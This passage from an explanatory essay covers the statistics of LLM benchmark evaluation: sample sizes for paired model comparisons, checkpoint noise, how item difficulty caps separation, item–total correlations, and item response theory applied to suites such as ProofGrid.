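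Testing more pairs can also produce more false positives. If all 15 systems were equally good, about five of the 105 pairs would still differ significantly at the 0.05 level by chance. NTCIR, a Japanese programme for evaluating search systems, therefore recommends on its software page (2016) testing all pairs together rather than separately.

Discriminative power comes much closer than delta to measuring resolution, but it does not measure validity. Sakai's lecture *Metrics, Statistics, Tests* (Sakai, 2013) discusses an objection from Mark Sanderson, who imagined a metric that scores Bing above Google on every query. Its discriminative power would be 100%, and it would be useless. Sakai replies that this would be cheating, because a metric may use only the results and the correct answers, not the name of the search engine. This rules out Sanderson's example, but a metric that rewarded long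 answers could still consistently separate models that write long answers from models that write short ones, without using their names. Sakai accepts the general point that discriminative power does not show whether a metric measures the right thing.

### How many items a comparison needs

When two models answer the same items, a comparison can be more precise than their separate standard errors suggest. Both models tend to do well on easy items and badly on hard ones, so part of the luck in the choice of items affects them equally and cancels out. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses this to calculate how many items a benchmark needs to resolve a given gap.

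For each item, let D be model A's result minus model B's, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. D is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if they are both right or both wrong. The average of D over all items is the gap in accuracy. If the models' accuracies are a and b, and ρ is the correlation between their results across items, the variance of D is:

σ² = a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) − 2ρ√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

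The first two terms are the variances of the two models' results. The last term is the variation the two models share, which cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. The standard error of the gap over N items is σ/√N.

A gap is significant at the 0.05 level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. But a benchmark on which the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors would miss it half the time, since the measured gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. To find the gap 80% of the time, the usual target, the true gap has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, or 2.80 in total. This gives three quantities:

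- Items required to detect a gap d: N* = (2.80 × σ/d)²
- Smallest gap detectable with N items: 2.80 × σ/√N
- Resolution ratio: N/N*, the number of items a benchmark has divided by the number it needs for the measured gap

In Kotawala's example, two models have accuracies of 0.65 and 0.60, and their item scores have a correlation of 0.30. The variance of the difference between their item scores is 0.2275 + 0.24 − 0.14, or about 0.327, so the benchmark needs 1,028 items to detect the five-point gap. A benchmark with 500 items would have a resolution ratio of 500/1,028, or about 0.49.

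At these accuracies, only A is right on about 19% of items and only B on about 14%. The models get the same result on the remaining 67%, and those items say nothing about which model is better. The more the models' results overlap, the fewer items are needed, as the same formula shows for other correlations:

| Correlation between the models' results | Items needed to detect 65% against 60% |
|---|---|
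| 0 | 1,468 |
| 0.30 | 1,028 |
| 0.60 | 588 |
| 0.80 | 294 |

Pairing helps much less on a benchmark as small as AIME. Suppose the better model solves every problem the other one solves and a few more, which is the clearest possible lead. If the models were equally good, each extra problem would be like a coin toss that could have favoured either of them. Five tosses all come out the same way with a probability of 1 in 16, or about 6%, which is not significant at the 0.05 level. For six tosses, the probability is about 3%. So a lead of fewer than six problems, or 20 points, can never be significant on a single run of AIME 2024 under this significance test, yet the Discriminability Score's threshold is 2 points.

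### Which leaderboard gaps are large enough

Kotawala applied the resolution ratio to published results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. The first data set covered five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, which makes 40 comparisons. In 11 of them the ratio was below 1, so the benchmark was too small to detect a gap of that size reliably. The size of the gap largely determined the result:

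| Gap between the models | Comparisons | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| More than 5 points | 23 | 0 |

The four benchmarks differ in size, but for these models a two-point threshold would have been roughly right as a minimum and too lenient for some of the larger gaps. Pairing the models' results about halved the number of items required in the typical comparison, relative to a formula that treats the results as independent.

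A gap can be statistically significant and still unresolved. On HellaSwag, the sentence-completion benchmark, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B were 0.46 points apart over 10,042 items. This gap was just significant on one standard test (p = 0.049), but the resolution ratio was only about one half. If the true gap were exactly 0.46 points, a new set of items of the same size would give a significant result only about half the time.

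As Kotawala notes, the ratio for a single pair adds no information to the p-value. A ratio of 1 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005, so requiring a ratio of at least 1 amounts to using a stricter significance test. Bhargava and colleagues used an about equally strict test for their bias metric NDS, requiring that two 95% confidence intervals not overlap. For independent scores with equal standard errors, the intervals stop overlapping when the gap reaches 2.77 times its standard error. The ratio is easier to act on than the p-value, because a ratio of one half means that the benchmark needs to be twice as large.

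The second data set covered the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a 12,032-item test of academic knowledge. Kotawala compared each model with the one ranked just below it and found that four of the nine gaps were unresolved. Two of the comparisons show how much the correlation between models' results matters. The seventh and eighth models were 0.91 points apart, and the eighth and ninth were 0.86 points apart. The test had enough items to resolve the first gap, which needed 4,628, but not the second, which needed about 13,100 (recomputed from Kotawala's figures). The second gap needed more items mainly because the two models' results were less closely correlated (0.75 against 0.90), which the scores alone do not show.

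All these calculations assume that the items are independent draws from a larger pool. MMLU-Pro's items come from 14 subjects, and a model that is strong in law, for example, will tend to lead on many law questions at once. Such questions give less information than the same number of unrelated ones. The usual correction multiplies the number of items required by:

1 + (average number of items per subject − 1) × (correlation of D within a subject)

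With about 859 items per subject, even a small correlation between items in the same subject greatly increases the number needed to resolve a gap between two models. The models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart, and resolving that gap appeared to take 432 items when this correlation was ignored. But the size of the lead varied between subjects, giving a within-subject correlation of 0.036, which raised the requirement to 13,621 items, more than the benchmark has. After this correction, six of the nine gaps were unresolved.

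Four of nine is the better count if the ranking is meant to predict which model would do better on new questions from the same 14 subjects in the same proportions, because the subjects are then fixed. If MMLU-Pro is meant to represent academic knowledge in general, its subjects are themselves a small sample, and six of nine is more appropriate. Kotawala presents the correction as a sensitivity check, and other ways of grouping the items gave between five and nine unresolved gaps.

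### The effect of adding items

Testing each pair of models for a significant difference solves delta's main problem, but the result depends on the number of items. The standard error of the difference between two models' scores shrinks as items are added, so any real difference becomes significant on a large enough benchmark. Adding items can therefore raise the share of significant pairs even if the new items are no better than the old ones.

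For example, take six invented models whose true accuracies are 60%, 61%, 62%, 63%, 64% and 65%, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two models' results. If the measured scores match the true ones, three benchmarks built from the same kind of question would give these results:

| Items | Smallest significant gap | Pairs separated | DI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.2 points | 1 of 15 (7%) | 0.023 |
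| 2,000 | 2.1 points | 6 of 15 (40%) | 0.023 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 points | 15 of 15 (100%) | 0.023 |

The models and the type of question are the same in every row. DI stays at 0.023, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou would call strongly saturated, while the share of separated pairs rises from almost zero to 100%. Both indices are right, because the six models are close together and the largest benchmark can still put them all in order. But the 100% does not show that the largest benchmark has better questions than the smallest, or that the differences it finds are large enough to matter to anyone choosing a model.

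In *Statistical Significance, Power, and Sample Sizes*, Sakai (2017) reviewed 1,055 papers on search, looking for experiments that were too small to detect real differences or so large that even a tiny difference would count as significant. Many of the papers had no significance tests.

One way to compare metrics or benchmarks fairly is to give them all the same number of items. *Rank-Deviation Quality* (2026), a study of metrics for search systems, does this by drawing 300 random samples of 100 queries for each of 66 pairs of systems and recording how often a test finds a significant difference. It also reports how many queries each metric needs to reach 80% power for the typical pair. The equivalent number for benchmarks seems especially useful because running more items costs money. If one benchmark needs 300 items to separate two models and another needs 3,000, the first has more informative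 items for that pair, regardless of the benchmarks' sizes.

### Signal, noise and decisions

Noise comes from training as well as from the choice of items. A model's score can go up and down between checkpoints, the copies developers save as they train it. Heineman and colleagues found that the ARC-Challenge score of a model with one billion parameters varied by 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints. The questions were the same each time, so a standard error based on the choice of items would not measure this variation.

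Heineman and colleagues studied it because developers often use small models to make decisions about large ones. To choose between two collections of training text, a developer can train a small model on each, see which scores higher on a benchmark, and use the winning collection for the large model. This works only if the large models would have come out in the same order. They tested this with models trained on 25 different collections, or corpora. For each benchmark, they used the ranking of the small models, which had between 60 and 750 million parameters, to predict the ranking of the models with about one billion. They defined four quantities:

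- Signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ mean score, across the small models trained on the 25 corpora
- Noise = standard deviation of a model's scores over its last five checkpoints ÷ their mean, averaged over the small models
- Signal-to-noise ratio = signal ÷ noise
- Decision accuracy = the share of pairs of corpora that the small and large models rank in the same order

The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, and guessing would give a decision accuracy of 50%. Signal and noise are both divided by a mean score, so the division largely cancels out in the ratio, and the ratio does not favour hard benchmarks the way the Discriminability Score does.

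The signal-to-noise ratio accounts for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy across benchmarks (R = 0.791, as mentioned in the first section). Signal or noise alone accounts for much less. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and MMLU, a broad knowledge test, show why spread alone is not enough. Their signals were almost the same (0.056 and 0.054), but noise was 0.010 on CommonsenseQA and 0.004 on MMLU. When Heineman and colleagues varied which of the last five checkpoints they used, decision accuracy was more consistent on MMLU than on CommonsenseQA.

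The figure of 0.791 is probably somewhat too high, because Heineman and colleagues tried more than twenty measures of spread and chose the one that made the ratio predict decision accuracy best. In the appendix comparing these measures, the chosen one accounts for 57% of the variation, not 63%. But the result does not depend on that one choice. The standard deviation divided by the mean gives almost the same figure, and the average gap between pairs, which is essentially DI, gives 46%.

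One entry in that comparison looks like a mistake. The Gini coefficient accounts for only 9% of the variation, while the average gap divided by the mean accounts for 55%. The two measures, as defined in the appendix, differ only by a constant factor and should account for the same share, so the low figure is not good evidence against the Gini coefficient.

A correlation across benchmarks could also have another cause, such as the subject matter of the noisier benchmarks. A more direct test is to reduce the noise and see whether decisions improve. Heineman and colleagues did this by averaging each model's scores over several of its final checkpoints. When they did so for both the small and the large models, decision accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.3% for the combined score on all 30 benchmarks, and from 92.4% to 94.0% on HellaSwag. These gains are small, and accuracy fell slightly on a few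 benchmarks, but the overall result supports the idea that noise causes some of the wrong decisions.

Heineman and colleagues drew random subsets of different sizes from six benchmarks and found that adding items helped up to about 1,000, but brought very little further improvement on some benchmarks. A benchmark of over 30,000 questions that they generated with AutoBencher had more noise between checkpoints than a 300-question subset of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. This is probably because a change in the model between checkpoints can affect many answers at once, so its effect does not average out as the benchmark grows. A subset of 1,000 ARC-Easy questions also had higher decision accuracy than all of MMLU, which is more than ten times as large.

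## How does item difficulty limit separation?

An item can help separate two models only if one of them solves it and the other doesn't. Items that all models solve, or that none solve, make a benchmark longer without separating any pair. The number of pairs an item separates therefore depends on its difficulty, which puts an upper limit on the DI of the whole benchmark.

### Counting the pairs that an item separates

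Suppose k of n models solve an item. Each of those k models then differs from each of the n − k models that failed, so the item separates k(n − k) pairs. Twelve models form 66 pairs, which gives:

| Models that solve the item | Pairs separated | Share of the 66 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 12 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 or 11 | 11 | 17% |
| 2 or 10 | 20 | 30% |
| 3 or 9 | 27 | 41% |
| 4 or 8 | 32 | 48% |
| 5 or 7 | 35 | 53% |
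| 6 | 36 | 55% |

An item separates the most pairs of models when half the models solve it. The number of separated pairs falls slowly at first as the success rate moves away from half, and an item that only a third of the models solve still separates 32 pairs. Even the best item separates only a little over half of all pairs, because it divides the models into two groups and does not rank the models within each group.

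Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, applied this count to a benchmark of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, which twelve models answered. The 13% and 18% in this table are recomputed from the published figures:

| Models that solve the item | Items | Pairs separated by each | Share of all separations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 12 | 148 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 or 11 | 72 | 11 | about 13% |
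| 2, 3 or 10 | 52 | 20 to 27 | about 18% |
| 4 to 9 | 134 | 27 to 36 | 68.9% |

So a third of the items account for over two-thirds of the separations, and more than a third of the items account for none. Nearly all of the unanimous items were too easy rather than too hard: every model solved 143 of them, and no model solved the other five. (The counts come from strict string matching, and another scoring rule would change them.)

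An earlier draft of Pall's analysis treated items that eleven of the twelve models solved as almost uninformative. Pall corrected this because such an item separates the one model that failed from the other eleven. The boundary of the last group is a little arbitrary. An item that three models solve separates 27 pairs of models, as many as one that nine solve, but only the second belongs to the 134.

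Deleting the 148 unanimous items would increase every accuracy gap by 57%, because the same differences would be divided by 258 items instead of 406. But it would not make any comparison more certain. A test that counts only the items on which two models differ, like the coin-toss test for AIME in the previous section, would give the same result either way.

### The limit on DI

Take any two models on a benchmark of N items. Let a be the number of items that only the first model solves and b the number that only the second solves. Then a + b items separate the two models, but the gap between their scores is only |a − b| items, because successes on one side cancel successes on the other:

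|a − b| = (a + b) − 2 × (the smaller of a and b)

Now divide by N and average over all pairs of models. The left side becomes DI. The term a + b becomes the average share of pairs that an item separates, since counting separations pair by pair gives the same total as counting them item by item. So:

DI = average share of pairs separated − 2 × (average of the smaller of a and b) ÷ N

The amount subtracted is never negative, so DI cannot exceed the average share of pairs that the items separate. The two are equal only if the smaller of a and b is zero for every pair, which means no two items put any pair of models in opposite orders.

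The five-item table in the first section shows both parts of the formula. Items 2, 3 and 4 each separate four of the six pairs and the other two items separate none, so the average share of pairs separated is 12/30, or 0.40. The DI is lower, at 0.33, entirely because of models B and C. Of the two, only B solved items 2 and 3, and only C solved item 4.

In the Indian regulation study, the average share of items on which two models had different results is 0.229, or about 93 of the 406 items. The DI, recomputed from the strict scores, is 0.052, so two models' totals differed by only about 21 items on average. The higher-scoring model typically solved about 57 items that the other missed, and missed about 36 that the other solved.

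The average accuracy on a benchmark is enough to set a rough ceiling on DI. If the average is p, DI can be at most 2p(1 − p) × n/(n − 1), and it reaches this value only if all the items are equally difficult. With many models, an average above about 97.4% or below about 2.6% makes a DI of 0.05 impossible, so the benchmark must be "strongly saturated" in the terms of Arkoudas and Batzoglou.

The regulation benchmark has four types of task, which differ in difficulty. The last two columns are recomputed from Pall's strict scores:

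| Task | Average accuracy | Highest DI at that average | DI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 67.2% | 0.48 | 0.108 |
| Temporal reasoning | 77.8% | 0.38 | 0.090 |
| Regulatory interpretation | 84.0% | 0.29 | 0.065 |
| Contradiction detection | 91.5% | 0.17 | 0.067 |

The hardest task has the highest DI, but difficulty alone does not determine DI. Contradiction detection has a much lower ceiling than regulatory interpretation but about the same DI.

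The DI of the whole benchmark, 0.052, is also lower than that of any single task, because models that did well on one task often did badly on another. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first on regulatory interpretation and tenth on contradiction detection, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill came last on regulatory interpretation and second on contradiction detection.

Tests of AI agents can have similarly low ceilings. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026) reports that, when scored by success rate, two systems get the same score on the same task 56% to 84% of the time across five benchmarks, with an average of 74.9%. The average gap between two systems therefore cannot exceed about 0.25 on the typical benchmark, however consistently the tasks rank them.

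### Why medium difficulty is not enough

Since items of medium difficulty separate the most pairs, it is tempting to think that a benchmark made of them must separate models well. Four models and six items are enough to show that this is false. Here are three invented benchmarks, with the models that solve each item:

| | Same pair | Every pair once | Staircase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | A, B | A, B | A |
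| Item 2 | A, B | A, C | A |
| Item 3 | A, B | A, D | A, B |
| Item 4 | A, B | B, C | A, B |
| Item 5 | A, B | B, D | A, B, C |
| Item 6 | A, B | C, D | A, B, C |
| Scores of A, B, C, D (%) | 100, 100, 0, 0 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 100, 67, 33, 0 |
| Average share of pairs separated | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| DI | 0.67 | 0 | 0.56 |

The items on the first two benchmarks are equally difficult. Exactly two of the four models solve each item, so each item separates four of the six pairs of models. If the same two models solve every item, DI is 0.67, the highest value possible with four models. If each possible pair of models solves one item, every model solves three items and DI is 0. In the second case, for example, A but not B solves items 2 and 3, and B but not A solves items 4 and 5.

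The staircase has a lower ceiling because four of its items are harder or easier than medium. But it reaches that ceiling and is the only one of the three that puts all four models in order. *Item Analysis for Educational Achievement Tests (Exams)*, a textbook chapter, similarly recommends that exams have a moderate spread of difficulty around an average of 50%.

Guessing can produce something close to the "every pair once" benchmark. If models guess on true-or-false questions, about half of them will get each question right, but a different half each time. The chapter gives optimum success rates that the psychometrician Frederic Lord published in 1952. They rise with the chance of guessing correctly, from 50% for open answers to 74% for four-option questions and 85% for true-or-false questions.

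Differences between models on individual items can also cancel out in the total score when the models favor different answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) examines 1,000 simple deduction puzzles from the bABI benchmark, which ask what animal a character is afraid of. The puzzles formed three clusters according to which models solved them, and the clusters matched the correct answers almost perfectly, with one for "sheep", one for "wolf", and one for "mouse" and "cat". Some models apparently tended to name particular animals. Two models that favor different animals could differ on hundreds of these puzzles and still get the same total.

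### Measuring whether an item agrees with the rest

Educational testers have two standard statistics for this kind of agreement. The older one compares the strongest and weakest test-takers:

upper–lower index = share of the upper group that solves the item − share of the lower group that solves it

The groups are usually the top and bottom 27% by total score. Metsämuuronen (2025), in *Dimension-corrected discrimination index*, traces the index to the 1930s and abbreviates it as "DI". This DI describes a single item and is unrelated to the DI of Arkoudas and Batzoglou.

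Findley (1954), in *A Rationale for Evaluation of Item Discrimination Statistics*, argued that this difference precisely reflects how effectively an item discriminates relative to others. Counting pairs with one member from each group shows why that is reasonable. Suppose each group has m members, and u in the upper group and l in the lower group succeed. The item puts u(m − l) pairs in the expected order and l(m − u) in the opposite order. The first count minus the second is m(u − l), which is the upper–lower index multiplied by the number of pairs, m².

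The other statistic is the item–total correlation, the correlation across models between success on the item (1 or 0) and the total score. It uses all the models, not only those with extreme scores. But the total includes the item, which raises the correlation, so many researchers leave the item out of the total and call the result the item–rest correlation. In the five-item table, item 4 has an item–total correlation of 0.45 and an item–rest correlation of 0, because the models that solved it did no better on the other items than those that failed it.

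The item–total correlation also has an exact link to the spread of the whole benchmark. If r is an item's correlation with the total and p is the share of models that solve it, then:

standard deviation of the models' accuracies = average over all items of r × √(p(1 − p))

An item that every model or no model solves counts as zero, and the standard deviation uses n as the divisor. The square root depends only on difficulty. It is 0.5 when half the models succeed, 0.3 when 90% do and about 0.1 when 99% do. The correlation measures agreement. An item adds much to the spread only when both the square root and the correlation are large.

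AI researchers report these statistics for models. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) applies the upper–lower index to questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and treats values above 0.20 as acceptable. *EduArt* (2026), an art-history benchmark, gives item–total correlations for 831 of its 871 items. The average correlation was 0.51, and 684 items reached 0.30, the paper's threshold for a good item. True-or-false questions averaged 0.25, as one might expect, since they are the easiest to guess.

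Difficulty and agreement are related in practice. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* calculates item–rest correlations for 66 older models on MMLU and 72 newer ones on MMLU-Pro. The paper's averages, leaving out unanimous items, are:

| Share of models that solve the item | MMLU items | Average correlation | MMLU-Pro items | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
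| Below 20% | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 20% to 40% | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 40% to 60% | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 60% to 80% | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 80% or more | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

On the hardest items, success had almost nothing to do with how good a model was on the other items. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guessed would be right 25% of the time. Items that fewer than 20% of models solved probably had a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key, and some of the successes on them were probably luck. The k(n − k) count includes the pairs of models that these items separate, even though those separations do little to rank better models higher.

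### What a negative value can mean

A negative correlation means that models with lower totals were more likely to solve the item. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used this to find faulty questions. They reasoned that if a total score captures a model's ability, better models should be more likely to solve every item, so correlations between items should be positive. On each of nine benchmarks, they flagged the fifty questions whose correlations with the other questions looked most suspicious, and experts reviewed them. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the flagged questions were flawed.

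Some of the flaws were in the grading. One arithmetic problem wrote prices in the form "$0.25", but the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", so models that followed the question's format failed. Other questions were ambiguous. A safety test used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that wrote about actual birds scored better.

An item can have a negative value without being flawed. It may test a different ability from most of the benchmark, as a law question would in a test that is mainly mathematics. The value may also be due to chance if there are few models. With twelve models, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.3, so a value of −0.2 could easily arise by chance. Truong and colleagues found that their method worked better with more models and more varied ones, and recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

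If developers delete every item with a low correlation, the remaining items will agree more closely, and DI will usually rise. But *Item Analysis for Educational Achievement Tests (Exams)* warns that this procedure tends to reject items chosen to predict some outside measure of ability. A higher DI after the deletions may only mean that the benchmark has become narrower.

### The same item in a different group

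Both statistics describe how an item worked in a particular group. Part of the reason is difficulty. Tristan Lopez (1998), in *The Item Discrimination Index*, shows that when more than 73% of a group solve an item, the upper–lower index cannot exceed (1 − p)/0.27. If 95% solve it, the maximum is 0.19, just below the 0.20 that counts as acceptable. The same item could score a perfect 1 in a weaker group in which half succeed. Tristan Lopez concludes that the values describe the sample rather than the item. (Item response theory, which the next section introduces, is an attempt to separate the two.)

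The range of ability in the group also affects how well an item discriminates. In the five-item table, item 4 has an upper–lower index of 0 when the top half is compared with the bottom half, but it is the only item that distinguishes A from B or C from D.

How much the values change depends on how different the new group is. For MMLU-Pro, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports repeated random draws of 72 models from a pool of 122. The new correlations were very close to the original ones across items (0.97 on average), but all the draws came from the same pool, so this shows stability only among broadly similar models. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compares models with human learners on reading questions. Item–rest correlations calculated from the models' answers had a rank correlation of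 only 0.23 with the learners' discrimination values.

### When harder items help

Harder questions do not necessarily separate better, though people often assume they do. Language models may make the same mistake. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) asked models which of two school mathematics problems discriminated better, and the models did worse than chance. The researchers suspect that the models confused discrimination with difficulty.

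Take an invented benchmark of 100 easy items on which four models score 96%, 94%, 92% and 90%, and suppose its developers add 100 harder ones:

| Added items | Scores on the added items (%) | Overall scores (%) | DI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96, 94, 92, 90 | 0.033 |
| Beyond every model | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 48, 47, 46, 45 | 0.017 |
| Medium, but models' successes cancel | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 73, 72, 71, 70 | 0.017 |
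| Medium, and in agreement with the ranking | 80, 60, 40, 20 | 88, 77, 66, 55 | 0.183 |

All three additions make the benchmark harder, but only the last one raises DI. Adding items that no model can solve halves it. So making a benchmark harder raises separation only if some but not all of the tested models can solve the new items, and mostly the same models solve each one.

Developers cannot be sure of this without testing models. Pall labelled the regulation questions easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps they required, but accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the twelve models. MMLU-Pro was designed to be harder than MMLU, yet at least 80% of the newer models solved 373 of the 1,000 items in the table above.

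The right difficulty also depends on which models need separating. Lord (1953), in *Optimum Level of Item Difficulty*, discussed tests that divide applicants into passes and fails. The best items for such tests are ones that half of the borderline applicants can solve, regardless of what share of all applicants can solve them. Suppose a buyer wants to choose among the best four of 24 models. If two of those four solve an item and every other model fails it, the item separates four of the six pairs that matter to the buyer, but only 44 of all 276 pairs. An item that only the top twelve models solve separates 144 pairs, but none of those six.

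## For which models does a benchmark separate best?

A benchmark can have a high index and still fail to separate the models that someone wants to compare. On the proof-writing task mentioned in the first section, the scores of the 24 models that Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested run from 15% to 99%. The DI, recomputed from the published scores, is 0.34, well above the 0.20 that they call strong. Splitting the models into three groups of eight shows where that separation occurs:

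| Models | Scores | DI within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Top eight | 88–99% | 0.048 |
| Middle eight | 46–85% | 0.174 |
| Bottom eight | 15–41% | 0.121 |

Eight models with neighbouring scores naturally differ less than all 24 do, so it is more useful to compare the groups with each other than with the full set. The task separates mid-scoring models more than three times as well as top-scoring ones. Among the top eight, its DI is low enough for the task to count as strongly saturated.

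### The two-parameter model

Item response theory (IRT) describes this unevenness without cutting the models into arbitrary groups. It is a family of statistical models that estimate ability and item properties together, from a table of right and wrong answers. The two-parameter version gives the probability that a model of ability θ solves an item as:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

An item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of solving it. The item's discrimination, a, determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability around that point. A model whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty has a 62% chance of solving it if a is 0.5, 73% if a is 1, and 88% if a is 2.

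These parameters play roughly the same roles as the success rates and item–total correlations of the previous section, but they should in principle be the same for weak and strong groups alike. (Only new models can show whether they are in practice.)

The ability scale has no natural zero or unit. Arkoudas and Batzoglou set the average ability of their 24 models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1 separately for each task, so an ability of 1 on one task is not the same as on another. For example, GPT-5.2's abilities of 0.61 on one proof-checking task and 1.58 on a proof-writing task are on different scales.

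### Where an item is informative

An item helps to measure ability if a small change in ability makes a large difference to the chance of success. The slope of the curve, which is aP(1 − P), measures that difference. But a single answer is partly a matter of luck, with a variance of P(1 − P). The item's information is the square of the slope divided by this variance:

information = a²P(1 − P)

An item's information is highest when a model's ability equals the item's difficulty, where P is one half. If the answers to different items are independent once ability is known, a benchmark's total information is the sum of its items' information, and the standard error of an ability estimate is about 1 ÷ √(total information).

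Take two invented items. The steep one has a = 2 and b = 0, and the flat one has a = 1 and b = 2:

| Ability | Steep item: chance of success | Steep item: information | Flat item: chance of success | Flat item: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 12% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.42 | 27% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.07 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 73% | 0.20 |

The steep item has twice the discrimination parameter, and for models of average ability it is almost ten times as informative. But above an ability of about 1.4 the flat item is more informative, and at an ability of 2 one flat item is more informative than three steep ones. Two strong models with abilities of 1.5 and 2.5 would be about 4 points apart on a benchmark of steep items and about 24 on a benchmark of flat ones. A developer who kept only the items with the highest discrimination could therefore end up with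 a worse benchmark for strong models.

Real items show the same pattern. Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe a proof-writing problem with discrimination a = 1.53 and difficulty b = 1.19. Its information is 0.58 for a model at about the level of Gemini 3 and roughly an eighth of that for a model at the level of Grok-3.

Benchmark designers therefore face a trade-off between precision and range. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains this by comparing a benchmark to a sensor that works only within a certain range. A thousand questions of equal difficulty give precise results near that difficulty and poor ones elsewhere. Varying the difficulty of those questions covers a wider range but leaves fewer questions at each level.

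The two-parameter model puts numbers on this. The area under an item's information curve always equals a, so changing the difficulty moves the information along the scale without adding any. Here are two invented benchmarks of 1,000 items, all with a = 2:

| Ability | Standard error, all difficulties at 0 | Standard error, difficulties spread evenly from −3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
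| 2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The first benchmark is better for comparing average models and much worse for comparing the strongest ones.

### ProofGrid's score for a range of abilities

Arkoudas and Batzoglou use item information to measure how well each task in their suite, ProofGrid, suits a chosen range of abilities. The calculation has four steps:

1. Fit the two-parameter model to the 24 models' answers on the task.
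2. Add up the information of all items at each level of ability.
3. Average this total over the chosen range.
4. Divide by the average that the same items would give if every difficulty lay exactly in the middle of the range.

The result lies between 0 and 1. For a single item, the average in step 3 has a simple form. For a range from θ₁ to θ₂, it is:

a × (P at θ₂ − P at θ₁) ÷ (θ₂ − θ₁)

An item thus counts for more if the chance of solving it rises a lot between the bottom and the top of the range. For abilities from 1 to 3, that chance rises by only 12 percentage points for the steep item, but it would rise by 76 points if the item's difficulty were 2. A task made of steep items with the original difficulty would therefore score 0.15 for this range, while a task made of the flat items would score 1, because their difficulty is already in the middle.

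The published scores for ProofGrid vary a lot, even within one task:

| Task | Range of ability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Proof masking (restoring hidden parts of proofs) | −2 to 0.2 | 0.63 |
| Checking automated proofs | −1.9 to −0.6 | 0.21 |
| Checking automated proofs | −0.5 to 0 | 0.81 |
| Checking automated proofs | −0.7 to 0.7 | 0.93 |
| Writing proofs about Tseitin formulas (a family of hard logic problems) | 0.9 to 3.1 | 0.845 |
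| Writing proofs in a Hilbert-style system (few rules, long proofs) | 0.5 to 3.2 | 0.70 |

Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that most of their tasks separate mid-tier models very well and several also separate leading ones, but none is particularly good at separating much weaker ones.

DI and this score can disagree because DI counts every pair of models. On the Tseitin problems, 13 of the 24 models share the lowest level of estimated ability, so 78 of the 276 pairs add little or nothing to DI. The score for abilities from 0.9 to 3.1 excludes those pairs. This score is more useful to someone interested only in leading models, but unlike DI, it requires every model's answer to every item.

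The score also has a weakness that isn't clear from its name, "normalized discrimination score". Step 4 keeps each item's discrimination fixed, so the score measures whether the difficulties suit the range, not how much information the items provide. For abilities from 1 to 3, a task made up of nearly useless items with a = 0.2 and b = 0 would score 0.96. The steep items would score only 0.15, even though each gives about twelve times as much information in that range. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also call the measure a "band-targeting score", which is more accurate. They separately define average information per item, and a reader needs both numbers to tell whether a task is well aimed and informative.

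A benchmark can also have a high score for a range that contains few or no models. On the Hilbert-style task, about sixty items have difficulties near 2.1, but none of the 24 models has an ability between 1.6 and 3.2. The items in that gap mainly separate Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 3.27, from the other models. They might separate future models that fall within the gap, but the data cannot confirm this yet.

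The estimates are also uncertain. Educational testers usually have many more test-takers than items, whereas ProofGrid has 24 models and hundreds of items, so each item's two parameters are estimated from 24 right-or-wrong answers. Arkoudas and Batzoglou add assumptions about plausible values to prevent extreme estimates, but they warn that the discrimination estimates remain fragile. They also find that problems from the same family often require the same trick. Treating such problems as independent would overstate their total information, so for one task they fit separate statistical models to different families.

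### Steep items and leading models

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, applied IRT to eleven established benchmarks with 41,871 items in total. They tested twelve models, of which eight were strong, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, and four were much weaker. Their method, PSN-IRT, uses one neural network to estimate the models' abilities and another to estimate the items' properties. It adds two parameters to the curve:

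P = c + (d − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The guessing rate, c, is the chance that a very weak model succeeds. The feasibility, d, is the highest chance of success a very strong model can reach, which may be below 1 if the question is ambiguous.

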